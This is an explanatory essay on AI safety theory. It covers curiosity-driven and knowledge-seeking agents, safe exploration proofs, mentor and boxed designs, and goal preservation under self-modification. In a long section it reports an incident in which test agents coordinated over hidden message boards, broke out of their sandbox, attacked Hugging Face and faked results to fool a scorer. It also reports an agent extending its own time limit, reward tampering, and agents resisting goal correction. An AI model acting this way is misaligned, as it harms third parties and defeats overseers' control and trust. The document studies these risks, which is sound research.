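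Bengio and colleagues answer that people can choose the experiments with the system's help. For each possible experiment, the Predictor can estimate how likely each result is under each theory, and a simple program can use those estimates to calculate the expected information gain. In the lake example, closing the mill would yield about 0.4 bits and testing the fish for the chemical about 0.3. An agent that cared only about information would close the mill, but a scientist might well test the fish, because it's almost as informative and nobody loses a summer's wages.

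The scientist's role matters because connecting the same program to a robotic laboratory and having it always run the most informative experiment would create a knowledge-seeking agent.

Other researchers are already automating the choice. ARIA (2026), a British agency that funds research, tested a system called Albert in which one component proposes hypotheses and experiments, and another, the "Director", chooses which hypothesis to test next. A different system, confusingly named The AI Scientist, does everything from finding an idea to writing it up. According to Vector Institute's *The AI Scientist* (2026), one of the system's papers passed peer review at a workshop. A laboratory that wants results quickly may prefer these systems because they don't have to wait for a person to decide.

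### Competing with companies that build agents

Companies have a similar reason to prefer agents. Many customers want software that does the work, and a system that only estimates probabilities leaves them to do it themselves. Such a system might also be more expensive. Another commenter on the 2025 paper suggested that agency helps a system reach a given level of ability, so a less agentic system might need more computing power to reach the same level, and that the extra computing power could bring back some of the agency.

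LawZero's best reply is that it doesn't need to win this competition, because companies could keep building agents and use Scientist AI to check them. A company might pay for that if its agents had already caused an expensive accident, but if the guardrail blocked too many harmless actions, the company might be tempted to raise the limit or switch it off. LawZero is also working on agentic versions of Scientist AI, which the 2026 theorem doesn't cover. These would no longer be AI that understands without acting, though they might be safer than ordinary agents because people could read their goals in the scaffold's code.

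So far, LawZero has published mostly theory, along with some experiments on other developers' models. In one set of experiments, its researchers disturbed the internal activity of language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters while the models processed one sentence, then asked them to identify that sentence. LawZero reports that all the models could do this easily, often with perfect accuracy. Developers have used one of these disturbances, called dropout, in training, so a model that can detect it might also be able to tell when it is being trained. That would be a reason to worry about ordinary models, but the experiments don't test Scientist AI.

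The project has far more money than the $40 million from philanthropists it had at launch. LawZero (2026) announced in July that the chip company NVIDIA had donated computing resources to train and evaluate parts of the system at scale. In September, Canada and Germany committed up to 300 million Canadian dollars (LawZero, 2026). The money will help pay for an office in Berlin and a computing partnership in Canada, according to Soltys's *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (2026). Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026) reported in November that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, and that the system will first be used to monitor other companies' agents.

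## Whether exploring to learn requires dangerous actions

Bengio would leave experiments to people, while a knowledge-seeking agent would choose its own. This difference matters only if some learning requires dangerous actions. Much learning doesn't. An AI can find out what a known poison does by reading hospital records, for example. But nobody can look up what a new drug does to the liver, or how much water an untested dam will hold. Someone has to run a test, and the test may cause the harm it was meant to detect.

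### Mistakes that nobody can undo

Programs that learn by trial and error usually practice where mistakes do little harm. A chess program can lose a million games in training because each game starts afresh. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, point out that nearly all the theory of learning likewise assumes that either somebody resets the program from time to time or it can always get back from wherever it ends up. The program can then try everything, since it will have time to make up for any mistake, but a self-driving car can't make up for a crash by driving well afterward.

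A problem called "Heaven or Hell" illustrates the difficulty. An agent has two buttons. One leads to high rewards forever and the other to low rewards forever, and the agent can't tell which is which before pressing one. If somebody restarts the world every morning, the agent can press either button and will know the answer by the second day, losing one day at most. If the world never restarts, the agent has an even chance of getting low rewards forever, and greater intelligence wouldn't improve the odds.

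Some researchers have avoided the problem by judging an agent only on how well it does from wherever it has ended up. By that standard, an agent that pressed the wrong button counts as a success, because nothing it could do in Hell would be any better. Some of the best-known guarantees about learning agents use this standard.

### An agent that has to try everything

*A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) presents an agent with one of the strongest such guarantees, called Inq, short for Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner. Inq's final goal is reward, but it explores like KL-KSA, the agent that seeks information gain. It considers "expeditions" of every length, and is more likely to follow one the more it expects to learn, but follows long ones less often. At any step, the chance that it follows a given expedition is at most 1 in 2 for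 an expedition of one step, 1 in 12 for two steps, and 1 in 36 for three.

Cohen and colleagues proved that Inq eventually does as well as possible from its current position in any world that a computer could simulate, as long as it doesn't become more and more farsighted over time. In 400-square mazes, Inq performed about as well as BayesExp and better than an agent that picks one hypothesis at a time and acts as if it were true. But they conceded that an agent could destroy itself on the first step, receive no reward from then on, and still meet the standard in their proof.

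Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) proved in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that the standard of asymptotic optimality is itself dangerous. An agent guaranteed to end up acting optimally in every possible world has to keep trying everything. Any event, including the agent's own destruction, will therefore either happen eventually or become impossible for the agent to bring about.

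Suppose a lever gives an agent a reward of 0.6 a day, on a scale from 0 to 1, and a red button has given it nothing each time the agent pressed it. The agent decides never to press the button again. But in some possible world with the same history so far, the next press would bring a reward of 1 a day forever. The agent would stop pressing in that world too, and would get 0.6 a day forever instead of 1, which breaks the guarantee. So the agent has to press the button again. If it gets nothing, the same argument applies to the next press and every press after that.

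If each press has a 1% chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving *N* presses is 0.99 to the power of *N*, which is 37% after 100 presses, less than 1% after 500, and about 1 in 23,000 after 1,000. Because the agent never permanently stops pressing, its chance of surviving forever is zero.

The theorem has three conditions. The first is the guarantee, known as strong asymptotic optimality. In every computable world, with probability 1,

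V*(h) − V(h) → 0

where *h* is the agent's history so far, V* is the most reward it could expect from its current position, and V is what it can expect from its own way of acting.

The second condition is the "No Heaven" assumption, which says that the agent can't receive near-maximal rewards forever in the real world. An agent that got a reward of 1 every day forever could safely ignore the button, since no possible world would offer a higher reward. The assumption allows the agent to get the maximum reward now and then, even infinitely often.

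Finally, the agent must keep getting chances to cause the event. A recognizable situation must keep recurring in which a plan of fixed length would have at least some fixed chance of working. Otherwise the event has become "inaccessible". When the event is the agent's destruction, Cohen and colleagues call the agent incapacitated. A chess program can work well without being able to destroy itself, but an autopilot with no way to crash the plane probably couldn't fly it.

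They also proved a slightly weaker result for agents, such as BayesExp, that are optimal only on average over time.

### How much the theorem should worry anyone

The theorem puts no limit on how long the agent can stay intact. Inq's inventors mention that an agent could explore with probability 1/*t* on step *t* and never stop for good. If our agent pressed the button on that schedule, with one step per day, it would press it about 14 times in the first million days (about 2,700 years) and have an 87% chance of being intact at the end. The immediate danger comes from exploring heavily at the start, when the agent knows least.

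The guarantee is also much stronger than anyone needs. It covers every possible world, including ones where jumping off a roof for the thousandth time makes you immortal. One of the three people who proved the theorem recalls wondering as a child whether a jump from high enough would turn into flight, and being bothered that there was no safe way to find out. Sensible people accept that they will never test some ideas, even though one of them might be right.

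AIXI, the ideal reward seeker, can make the same choice. In a simplified example from Cohen and colleagues, it can take a guaranteed reward of 0.5 at each step or press a button that might start giving a reward of 1 at some unknown time. Early on, the button is worth trying. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, it becomes at least 99% sure the button will never produce a reward, and another try is no longer worth giving up the 0.5. BayesExp corrects this tendency to stop exploring, but Cohen and colleagues think stopping seems reasonable.

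The theorem implies that designers can't guarantee both that a learning machine will find the best policy in any world and that it will stay safe while looking for it, though it doesn't imply that every such machine will destroy itself. These goals conflict in medicine or engineering, where some untested options are very good and others are terrible.

### Whether a knowledge seeker would be more careful

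The theorem is about reward, so it doesn't directly cover KL-KSA. Leike and Hutter note that knowledge seekers are also strongly asymptotically optimal in deterministic worlds, with information taking the place of reward. But the theorem's proof uses an imagined world in which one more press brings the maximum reward forever. An agent that starts with finite uncertainty can't keep gaining information at the maximum rate forever, so the same proof doesn't work for it.

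KL-KSA also avoids inescapable traps, as Orseau and colleagues proved, and an invented example suggests how cautious this could make it. Suppose the red button either does nothing or destroys the agent, and that the agent would register the result either way. Pressing the button provides some information, but if the button is fatal, the agent loses everything it would have learned later. It should press only if

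information from pressing > chance that the button is fatal × knowledge still to come

| Chance that the button is fatal | Information from pressing | The agent presses if it has less than this left to learn |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 bit | 2 bits |
| 10% | 0.47 bits | 4.7 bits |
| 1% | 0.08 bits | 8.1 bits |
| 0.1% | 0.011 bits | 11.4 bits |

An agent curious about the universe has far more than 11 bits left to learn, so it would leave the button until it had done almost everything else. This makes it much more careful than Inq, but only if it suspects that the button might be fatal. Without a reason to suspect danger, it could still take a fatal action.

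Now suppose the button might instead release poison gas over a distant town. The agent will survive either way, so it risks losing only the knowledge it could still gain from the town. That loss may be close to zero if the agent has already studied the town thoroughly or could learn the same things from a thousand similar towns. The calculation that makes the agent careful with itself would then give the townspeople almost no protection, and the agent would press the button to find out what it does.

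The theorem about reward seekers is in one respect worse for people than its title suggests, because it covers every event, including the gassing of the town. If the agent keeps getting chances to release the gas, it eventually will. To prevent this, people would have to make the event inaccessible, for example by removing the gas. A lock that failed once in a million attempts might last for a very long time, but it wouldn't be enough for an agent that never stopped trying.

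A defender of curious AI could fairly reply that knowledge makes many dangerous experiments pointless. An agent that has read the button's wiring diagram learns nothing by pressing the button. Today's AI systems start with most of what people have written down, unlike an agent placed in an unfamiliar maze, and simulations can answer many of the remaining questions. This is a good reason to expect fewer dangerous experiments, but some questions could still be answered only by a dangerous experiment, and a knowledge seeker would have no reason to avoid running it.

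### Mentee, which lets a person explore

Cohen and colleagues propose that the agent leave exploring to a mentor, who might be a human. Their agent, Mentee, normally takes whatever action it expects to bring the most reward, but it sometimes hands control to the mentor, who then decides what to try. It does this more often when it expects to learn a lot, either about the world or about how the mentor behaves.

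A proof shows that the chance of Mentee deferring to the mentor falls to zero, and that Mentee eventually collects at least as much reward as the mentor would. Mentee starts with a finite amount of uncertainty, so it can't keep expecting to learn a lot from the mentor forever. Once it has little left to learn, it can predict the results of the mentor's actions, and it will act differently only if it expects to do better. The proof assumes that Mentee considers the true world and the mentor's true behavior possible from the start, and that its horizon doesn't keep growing.

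A simplified version of Mentee was tested in a 10-by-10 maze. Some squares gave a reward of 1 three times in four. Each square had a 20% chance of being a trap, which gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee did better on average than the mentor, and better than Inq, BayesExp and the agent that acts on one hypothesis at a time. These other learning agents explored until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to the mentor on only about 6.7% of its steps.

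This is encouraging because the mentor was hardly an expert. But it knew where every trap was, which is more than a human mentor would know about a new drug. Cohen and colleagues also acknowledge that only Mentee's exploration is safe. When it pursues reward instead, it could generalize badly from what it has learned and walk into a trap.

They considered letting the mentor veto dangerous actions instead, and think this would be better if the mentor could recognize every danger. But an agent might find a complicated plan that no person would carry out or recognize as dangerous. A mentor who only has a veto might let that plan through, whereas one who acts for the agent won't carry it out. Scientist AI could also let such a plan through when checking other agents, unless it recognizes dangers that people would miss.

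The drawback is that Mentee's exploration is limited to things the mentor might do. Mentee isn't guaranteed to make a discovery that requires an experiment no mentor would try. Cohen and colleagues compare the arrangement to childhood, when parents try to keep the world safe enough that a child who explores it might break an arm but not a neck.

### BoMAI, the agent in a sealed room

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) proposes a more elaborate design that uses a human explorer, called Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI). BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives it rewards. If the operator opens the door, the episode ends and BoMAI gets zero reward for the remaining time. BoMAI is designed to maximize only its reward in the current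 episode.

The AI's rewards for the episode would be fixed before its actions could affect the outside world, so taking over the world would not increase them. Cohen and colleagues present this as an exception to instrumental convergence.

A human mentor, separate from the operator, takes over for a whole episode when BoMAI expects to learn enough from it. As with Mentee, the mentor takes over less and less often. BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would, and it can exceed the mentor's level. Cohen and colleagues expect that it could propose groundbreaking cancer research if an operator typed in enough data about the disease. People would then have to test the proposals outside the room.

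BoMAI has to learn how its rewards work, which complicates the safety argument. It might infer that its reward is the number the operator types, or that its reward is whatever number ends up in the computer's memory, which somebody could change after the door opens. Both hypotheses fit the past perfectly if nobody has ever tampered with the memory. But under the second, BoMAI would have an incentive to trick the operator into arranging some tampering later.

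Cohen and colleagues therefore penalize theories that need a lot of memory to predict what happens during an episode. A theory's starting weight is proportional to

β^ℓ

where ℓ is the number of memory cells it uses and β is between 0 and 1. If β is one half, ten extra cells reduce the weight about a thousandfold. Any accurate theory has to keep track of the room. The hope is that a dangerous theory must also keep track of the outside world during the episode, which would take more memory. If so, the chance that BoMAI eventually settles on harmless theories for good approaches 1 as β approaches 0.

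That "if" is an unproven assumption. The evidence for it, that some successful game-playing programs used more memory in larger environments, is only loosely related. The result also applies only in the limit. For the period before that, Cohen and colleagues argue informally that BoMAI would learn that opening the door ends its rewards long before it knew enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans. Nobody could run the full design, because BoMAI would have to simulate the entire world and many alternatives.

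Even if everything worked, BoMAI would try to give answers that convinced the operator, whether or not they were correct. Cohen and colleagues don't consider this dangerous, because people could discover the mistake and try again, perhaps by asking in the next episode for the best argument against the last answer. This seems too relaxed, because although the room can keep radio waves in, the operator will leave remembering everything BoMAI said. BoMAI would have no reason to cause a disaster outside the room, but it would have no reason to prevent one either if a persuasive wrong answer happened to lead to it.

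The same box could restrain a knowledge-seeking agent only if the agent's goal did not include anything it might learn after the door opened. An agent whose goal was to understand the universe in the long run would have a strong reason to get out.

### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

Mentee's guarantee has the weakness that the Heaven or Hell problem exposes. It compares Mentee with what the mentor could do from Mentee's current position, so Mentee could cripple itself early on and still satisfy the guarantee. Plaut and colleagues use a stricter comparison, in which the agent and its mentor start in the same place and then act separately. If the agent falls into a trap that the mentor would have avoided, the whole loss counts against the agent.

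The agent keeps a list of situations in which the mentor has helped it. Before acting, it looks for a similar situation in which the mentor took the action it is considering. If it finds one, it goes ahead. Otherwise it asks for help and does what the mentor would do. Plaut and colleagues proved that the agent's average shortfall compared with the mentor and the share of steps on which it asks for help both approach zero over a long enough period.

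This works only if what is safe in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. For example, a 3 mm spot on an X-ray probably carries about the same risk of cancer as a 3.1 mm spot. If the risk jumped at exactly 3 mm, the agent would need a measure of similarity that treated the two spots as very different. The agent has to recognize when something is unfamiliar, but it doesn't have to build a full description of the world.

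The agent may also need a lot of help. With *n* numbers describing each situation, the limit on the share of steps on which it asks falls in proportion to

T^(−1/(2n + 2))

where *T* is the total number of steps. Ignoring the other factors in the formula, if one number describes each situation, the limit over a million steps is about 3%. With ten numbers it is 53%, and getting it down to 1% would take 10 to the power of 44 steps. The agent might need much less help in practice, but the theorem doesn't promise that anyone could soon send the mentor home.

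*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) considers an agent that has no mentor but can choose to do nothing. At each step, the agent either abstains, for a reward of 0, or follows a policy that works well in familiar situations. The policy can never earn more than 1, but it might do unlimited damage in unfamiliar situations. When the agent abstains, it doesn't learn what would have happened if it had followed the policy.

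Liaw and Plaut proved that caution is necessary. If very unfamiliar situations are common enough, acting even once without checking how unfamiliar the situation is can have an infinite expected loss. They also proved that caution is not always enough. If every situation is far from anything familiar, the agent can't safely find out whether acting would help, so it might abstain forever and miss a reward of 1 every time. Their own algorithm acts only within a trusted region and stops acting in parts of that region where the evidence shows harm. Its losses per step shrink toward zero when situations keep coming from the same source, but it is practical only when a few numbers can describe each situation. It also requires doing nothing to be safe, which often isn't the case for a surgeon halfway through an operation.

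Both designs fit badly with an AI that seeks knowledge for its own sake. An agent can usually learn the most in unfamiliar situations, so KL-KSA would often seek out the situations where the other two agents would call for help or do nothing. A designer could add either rule to a knowledge seeker, but an agent with knowledge as its only final goal would have a reason to get around the rule, because it would tend to stop the agent when there was the most to learn.

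## Whether today's AI agents seek information against people's wishes

The agents in these proofs exist only in theory or in small mazes. Companies build today's agents on language models and train them mostly to complete tasks. Some have tried hard to get information that people didn't want them to have, but there is little evidence that they sought it for its own sake.

### Whether current agents are curious

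A curious scientist with a new material would form some theories about it, work out which experiment would best tell them apart, run that one, and let the result guide the next. Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, argue that today's language-model agents do something cruder. They generate a variety of ideas, test them in no particular order, and add the failures to the text in front of them. The group includes Schmidhuber, who defined curiosity as compression progress, and it would call an agent curious only if it meets four conditions:

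1. It predicts how its surroundings will respond to its actions.
2. Its predictions improve during the task because of what it observes.
3. It chooses actions for how much they are likely to improve its predictions.
4. It keeps what it has learned after the observations drop out of its context window, the limited amount of text that a model can take in at once.

A fifth condition, that the agent chooses its own questions, applies only to "open-ended" curiosity. The AI Scientist, an automated research system, does not meet it because people still define the problem it works on.

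The main argument is that a model's parameters stay fixed while people use it. An engineer can make its answers more random, or ask for a hundred and keep the best, but neither makes the model better at predicting the world. A model does predict better as its context fills with observations, and Amayuelas and colleagues grant that this could satisfy the first two conditions. But they argue that the agent still chooses its actions to finish the task, and that it loses what it learned once the context is full.

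The fixed parameters therefore matter less than they first seem to. Amayuelas and colleagues themselves cite a system called WorldLLM that meets all four conditions without changing its parameters. It keeps a set of theories about its surroundings in ordinary language, revises them as it goes, and seeks out situations they predict badly. The third condition matters most, and it is hard to check in a commercial model, whose reasons for choosing an action may be hidden in its parameters. For such models, Amayuelas and colleagues conclude only that nobody has demonstrated curiosity, which is much weaker than their headline claim that current agents explore by chance.

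### Potions and planted answers

The closest thing to contrary evidence comes from *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026), which compared five models with 175 people in a game about brewing potions. On each of 144 turns, the player chose one of six potions and guessed its recipe. A player who had found one recipe could repeat it and succeed every time, but would learn nothing about the other five potions. People tended to work their way through the potions, even though they got no extra reward for learning and didn't know a test would follow. GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B tended to repeat a potion they had already solved. These two models succeeded more often than people during the game, but their scores fell sharply on the test, which covered every potion.

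Gemini 2.5 Pro, the exception, learned nearly all the recipes and went through the potions in regular cycles, as people did, a pattern that is hard to attribute to chance. It may have been curious, or it may have learned in training that a game with six potions is about learning six recipes, and played as the experimenters seemed to want. Conversations are no easier to interpret. *What Makes a Question Curious?* (2026) found that reflective and exploratory questions from a model can keep people curious, but a model could ask such questions without any drive to learn the answers.

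Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, tested whether agents would follow up unexpected but useful information by planting a complete solution to each task where the agent was likely to come across it. On command-line tasks, the agents saw the solution in about 80% of runs but opened or used it in only 37–50%. In more than 90% of runs on everyday tasks such as managing email, they saw a notice that a certain command would return the full solution, but they used the command in fewer than 7% of runs.

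Some of the agents may have left the solutions alone because using them looked like cheating. The solutions would also have helped with the task, so the experiment tests the value of information rather than curiosity. Agents that ignore an available answer seem unlikely to break into anything to find one, but the result depended on how much the agents reasoned. When Engländer and colleagues raised one model's reasoning effort from low to high, its use of the planted solution rose from 11% to 37% of command-line runs. Agents did break into something three months later, when they ran on a more capable model with far more reasoning.

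### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. Each task in the test, called ExploitGym, required an agent to use one specified flaw in a program to retrieve a secret string of text. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work alone, without internet access. Many had impossible tasks, because the specified flaw gave no way to reach the secret.

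Agents that were stuck found a way to leave messages for one another. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents used the main message board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. They got deep into its systems and took some private data. METR, which evaluates AI models, traced about 95% of the agents to an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

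People were slow to realize what was happening. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that an internal team had seen an agent using a message board in late May, but the leaders who handled a security problem in early July didn't know about the board or what it meant. They rebuilt the affected system, which happened to erase the messages, and the agents had a new board within days. Hugging Face shut the agents out on July 13. OpenAI's own monitoring didn't raise the alarm until July 19. By then, agents had also gained control of one of OpenAI's research clusters.

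The agents often recognized that nobody had authorized the attack. One noted in its reasoning that the user had given permission to attack only the test server. Another accepted that the attack was outside its task, but went ahead because the task was impossible and its peers were doing it. A few held back. One refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to a dataset because it considered the plan manipulative. METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none of them did.

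### What the agents wanted to know

METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how ExploitGym scored them. The best evidence is that, within hours of setting up the board, they had already worked out how to produce the secret string for any task without doing the task. But the paper describing ExploitGym had led them to believe that a scorer would read the record of their work and reject a string obtained in the wrong way. They hoped that Hugging Face held clues about how to fool this scorer. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so they could have handed in their strings and passed.

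METR also had AI agents read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack during the busiest hour and list every motive they could find:

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Credentials or infrastructure to share | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
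| A way to reset the program they were attacking | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When the AI readers had to choose one primary motive for each agent, they chose the scorer for about 60 agents and solutions or records for about 30. These numbers are rough because METR's staff had little time to check them, and because the readers ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, which tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. OpenAI also set the scope of the investigation and could redact the report. In its own account, OpenAI instead describes attempts to look up solutions as a primary driver of the incident. This disagreement hardly matters for the question of curiosity, since an agent could want either kind of information to improve its score.

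Other evidence also suggests that the agents were pursuing a higher score rather than acting out of curiosity. OpenAI found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Curious agents would presumably have explored whether or not their tasks were solvable. Agents with solvable tasks may have finished sooner and had less time to explore, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap. One of the main organizers also seemed to lose interest in Hugging Face after a search there found no connection to the test, although its transcript ends soon afterwards.

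Some agents, however, risked failing their own tasks so that others could learn about the scorer, and arranged for the information to reach the board after they had shut down. A knowledge-seeking agent would have gained nothing from this because it would never have seen the result, and an agent that cared only about its own task would have gained nothing either. These agents seem to have adopted the group's goals, perhaps because OpenAI had trained its models to work together on other tasks.

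The agents explored deliberately, using something like scientific methods to cheat on a test. When their machines kept resetting, they proposed explanations and dropped an early favorite after other agents reported counterexamples. One agent then built a monitoring system to tell some of the remaining explanations apart. The agents kept their findings on the board, where they would outlast any one agent's context. Some of their predictions were overconfident and wrong, but their behavior outwardly came close to meeting all four conditions in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*.

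The break-in is therefore evidence for part of Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis. Agents whose task was to retrieve a string of text sought knowledge, credentials and computing resources without needing to be curious. The break-in also partly supports Orseau's warning that reward seekers may cheat. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts that METR studied contain results the agents faked, mostly in small trials of ways to deceive the scorer. A knowledge-seeking agent would have had no score to fake, but it might have found a company's private servers interesting even if they held nothing about the test, which would have given it a reason to stay on them.

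### Other cases, and how a habit might form

In 2024, Sakana AI, the Tokyo company behind The AI Scientist, reported a much smaller incident. When the system's experiments ran past the time limit, it sometimes tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. It was trying to finish the work it had been given, so this too is evidence about how AI systems pursue assigned tasks, not about whether they are curious. Sakana's researchers could treat it as an oddity because the system was changing a number in its own experiment, not attacking anyone.

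By 2026 similar behavior was more common and more skillful. OpenAI reviewed a training run that contributed to its internal research model and found that agents had increasingly searched for hidden files and evaluation code, and that training had then reinforced these searches. In one case, an agent that was supposed to recreate a software package obtained the original, copied it, and received a high reward. METR mentions reports of improvised message boards among other companies' agents as well.

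Rewarding this kind of search might eventually produce something closer to curiosity. *A framework for single and multi-agent human-AI curiosity ecosystems* (Monosov, 2026) separates the immediate value of resolving a question from the value of what the answer may lead to later, and proposes that experience can change how much weight an agent gives each. Monosov is partly concerned with people who get used to quick, easy answers, and the paper reports no experiment. But if training rewards a model thousands of times for looking in hidden places, the model might keep looking even when nothing there could help it.

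The 44 agents that explored opportunistically could be an early sign of this. METR found that agents often had no clear idea how the attack would help them and just hoped to find something interesting to share. It paraphrases one agent as building a tool for its "intellectual value" and because it might help a peer. A simpler explanation is that an agent has to look in many places when it doesn't know where the useful information is.

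### What would count as evidence of curiosity

Amayuelas and colleagues want researchers to build agents that are really curious, while keeping that curiosity in line with human interests. They don't explain how to keep it in line, but they propose a two-step test for whether an agent is curious. A tester first gives the agent a choice between actions that are about equally useful for its task, and checks whether it prefers the more informative one. The tester then removes whatever part of the system rewards learning, and checks whether the preference disappears. The second step works only if the developer built such a part, but anyone could try the first on an ordinary agent.

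To test whether an agent seeks information for its own sake, researchers could give it an easy task, more budget than it needs, and access to two folders, one containing the scoring rules and the other a century of tide measurements. If the agent finishes the task and opens only the scoring rules, it is probably trying to raise its score. If it also reads the tide measurements, it may be curious, or it may simply open any folder it finds. Researchers could then ask it to leave both folders alone and see whether it goes against their wishes to get information it doesn't need for the task.

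It is hard to ensure that the agent also believes the measurements are useless. The agents in July spent days trying to fool a scorer that didn't exist, and a suspicious agent might study the tides in case they were part of the test. The result would be more convincing if an agent knowingly accepted a lower score to read the measurements.

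## Whether an AI keeps its goals when it changes itself

A test might show that an AI is curious today, but not that it will still be curious after it rewrites its own code or builds a successor. Musk needs the goal to last because he doesn't expect people to be able to correct a superintelligence. People who expect the goal to be slightly wrong worry instead that the AI will keep it and resist attempts to fix it.

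### Why an agent would protect its present goal

In *The basic AI drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that almost all advanced AI systems would protect their goals from change. The main example in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), a transcript of the lecture on that paper, is a robot whose only goal is to play chess.

The robot takes whatever action it expects to lead to the most chess, and it judges a change to its own goal in the same way. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) explains that the robot would resist an attempt to make it play checkers too, because it would then play less chess. It would resist even though the changed robot might be content with checkers, because the robot making the decision cares only about chess.

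Most people would make the same choice. *Curiosity Isn't Convergent* describes a hypothetical pill that would make you obsessed with manufacturing tiny titanium cubes. After taking it, you would beg people not to change you back, because then there would be fewer cubes, but that isn't a reason to take the pill.

A bad change to an agent's goal could ruin its whole future. Omohundro gives the example of a book-loving agent that ends up wanting to burn books, perhaps because an arsonist suggested it. Omohundro therefore expects powerful AI systems to study themselves carefully before they edit anything. If their designers left their goals implicit in a complicated algorithm, the systems would also try to work out those goals and state them clearly.

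This helps people if the original goal is good. An AI that wanted people to flourish would try to keep that goal through every upgrade. But the same reasoning applies to bad goals. Suppose designers meant an AI to learn as much as it could without hurting anyone, but training produced one that just wanted to learn as much as it could. Adding the missing condition would make it learn less, so it would resist the correction.

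Omohundro doubts that locking an AI out of its own code would solve this. The AI could build a second AI to do what it couldn't, or write a new layer of software on top of the old one and edit that instead.

There are exceptions. An agent might delete a rarely used part of its goal to save memory, or give itself a real desire for revenge and show it to its rivals to deter attacks. *Rational agents have universal drives* adds that a very poor system might accept payment to care about a marketer's products, and that a defeated military system might accept a partial change to its goals to avoid destruction.

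In each case the agent still judges the change by its present goal. Suppose the chess robot expects to play 1,000 more games, but its owners are 90% likely to switch it off unless it agrees to care equally about checkers. It can expect to play 100 games of chess if it refuses and 500 if it agrees, so it should agree. People therefore have some bargaining power over an AI's goals, but only while they can switch it off.

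*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025), a philosophy paper, argues that rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its goal. In one of its examples, as simplified by a critic in an online discussion, Marian wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a button. She doesn't press it. She paints on the first day and stops on the second, when she no longer wants a blue wall, so she never fails to pursue a goal she has at the time.

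The critic replied that Marian is irrational when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants the wall to be blue and knows that it won't be. This seems right for any agent that cares how things turn out. Other commenters pointed out that planning just two steps ahead would usually be enough to make an agent protect its goal. The paper's lead author agreed that keeping a goal usually helps to achieve it, and denied only that dropping one is irrational. An agent could in principle have a goal and not care whether it will still have that goal tomorrow, so whether it protects the goal depends on how it evaluates the future.

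### Three agents that can rewrite themselves

Everitt, Filan and colleagues had already worked this out mathematically in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016). At each step in their model, an agent chooses an ordinary action and also the goal or way of acting it will have at the next step. They assume the agent can make any change at any time, which overstates what a real system could do.

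One example is an AI that plays chess by typing its moves into a text interface. Its designer gives it a goal that rewards winning. The AI discovers that a bug in the interface lets it type a command that changes its goal to "return 1", which gives every possible situation a perfect score.

Suppose it has ten games left. If it keeps trying to win, it will win eight of them. If it changes its goal, it will have no reason to play well and will win only one, but it will score all ten as perfect. Everitt and colleagues distinguish three kinds of agent, which would evaluate these options differently:

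| Agent | Goal it uses to judge the future | How it expects to play after the change | Value of keeping the goal | Value of changing it | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The goal it will have then | Makes no difference | 8 | 10 | Changes it |
| Ignorant | Its present goal | As well as before | 8 | 8 | Either |
| Realistic | Its present goal | Badly | 8 | 1 | Keeps it |

The hedonistic agent chooses the future that will satisfy it most, whatever its goals are by then. Everitt and colleagues proved that no choice is better for such an agent than changing its goal to "return 1", which gives every outcome a perfect score. Afterwards it might not care whether anyone switches it off. In the worst case, it would care only about surviving to keep receiving perfect scores, and could be hard to stop.

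The ignorant agent judges the future by its present goal but ignores that the change will affect how it acts. It sees no difference between changing itself and staying the same, so it might ruin itself by accident. It might also damage its own hardware, which counts as self-modification in this model. For example, a Mars rover modifies itself if it drives into a rock and breaks its computer.

The realistic agent uses its present goal and also predicts what its changed self would do. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the possibility of self-modification is harmless if and only if an agent does both of these things. For the realistic agent, they proved that

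Q₁(h, πₜ(h)) = Q₁(h, π₁(h))

Here *h* is everything that has happened so far, π₁ is the agent's original way of choosing actions, and πₜ is its way of choosing them at step *t*, after any changes it has made to itself. Q₁ is an action's expected value under the original goal. So the changed agent always acts as well by that goal as the original would have.

The proof works one change at a time. Suppose a new version of the agent would do worse by the original goal after some possible observation. The agent could do better by taking the same ordinary action now and keeping its old way of acting, so it won't choose the new version. The version it does choose is therefore as good by the original goal as the old one, and the same argument applies to that version's next change. The agent can still rewrite its code to run faster, so designers don't need to punish self-modification.

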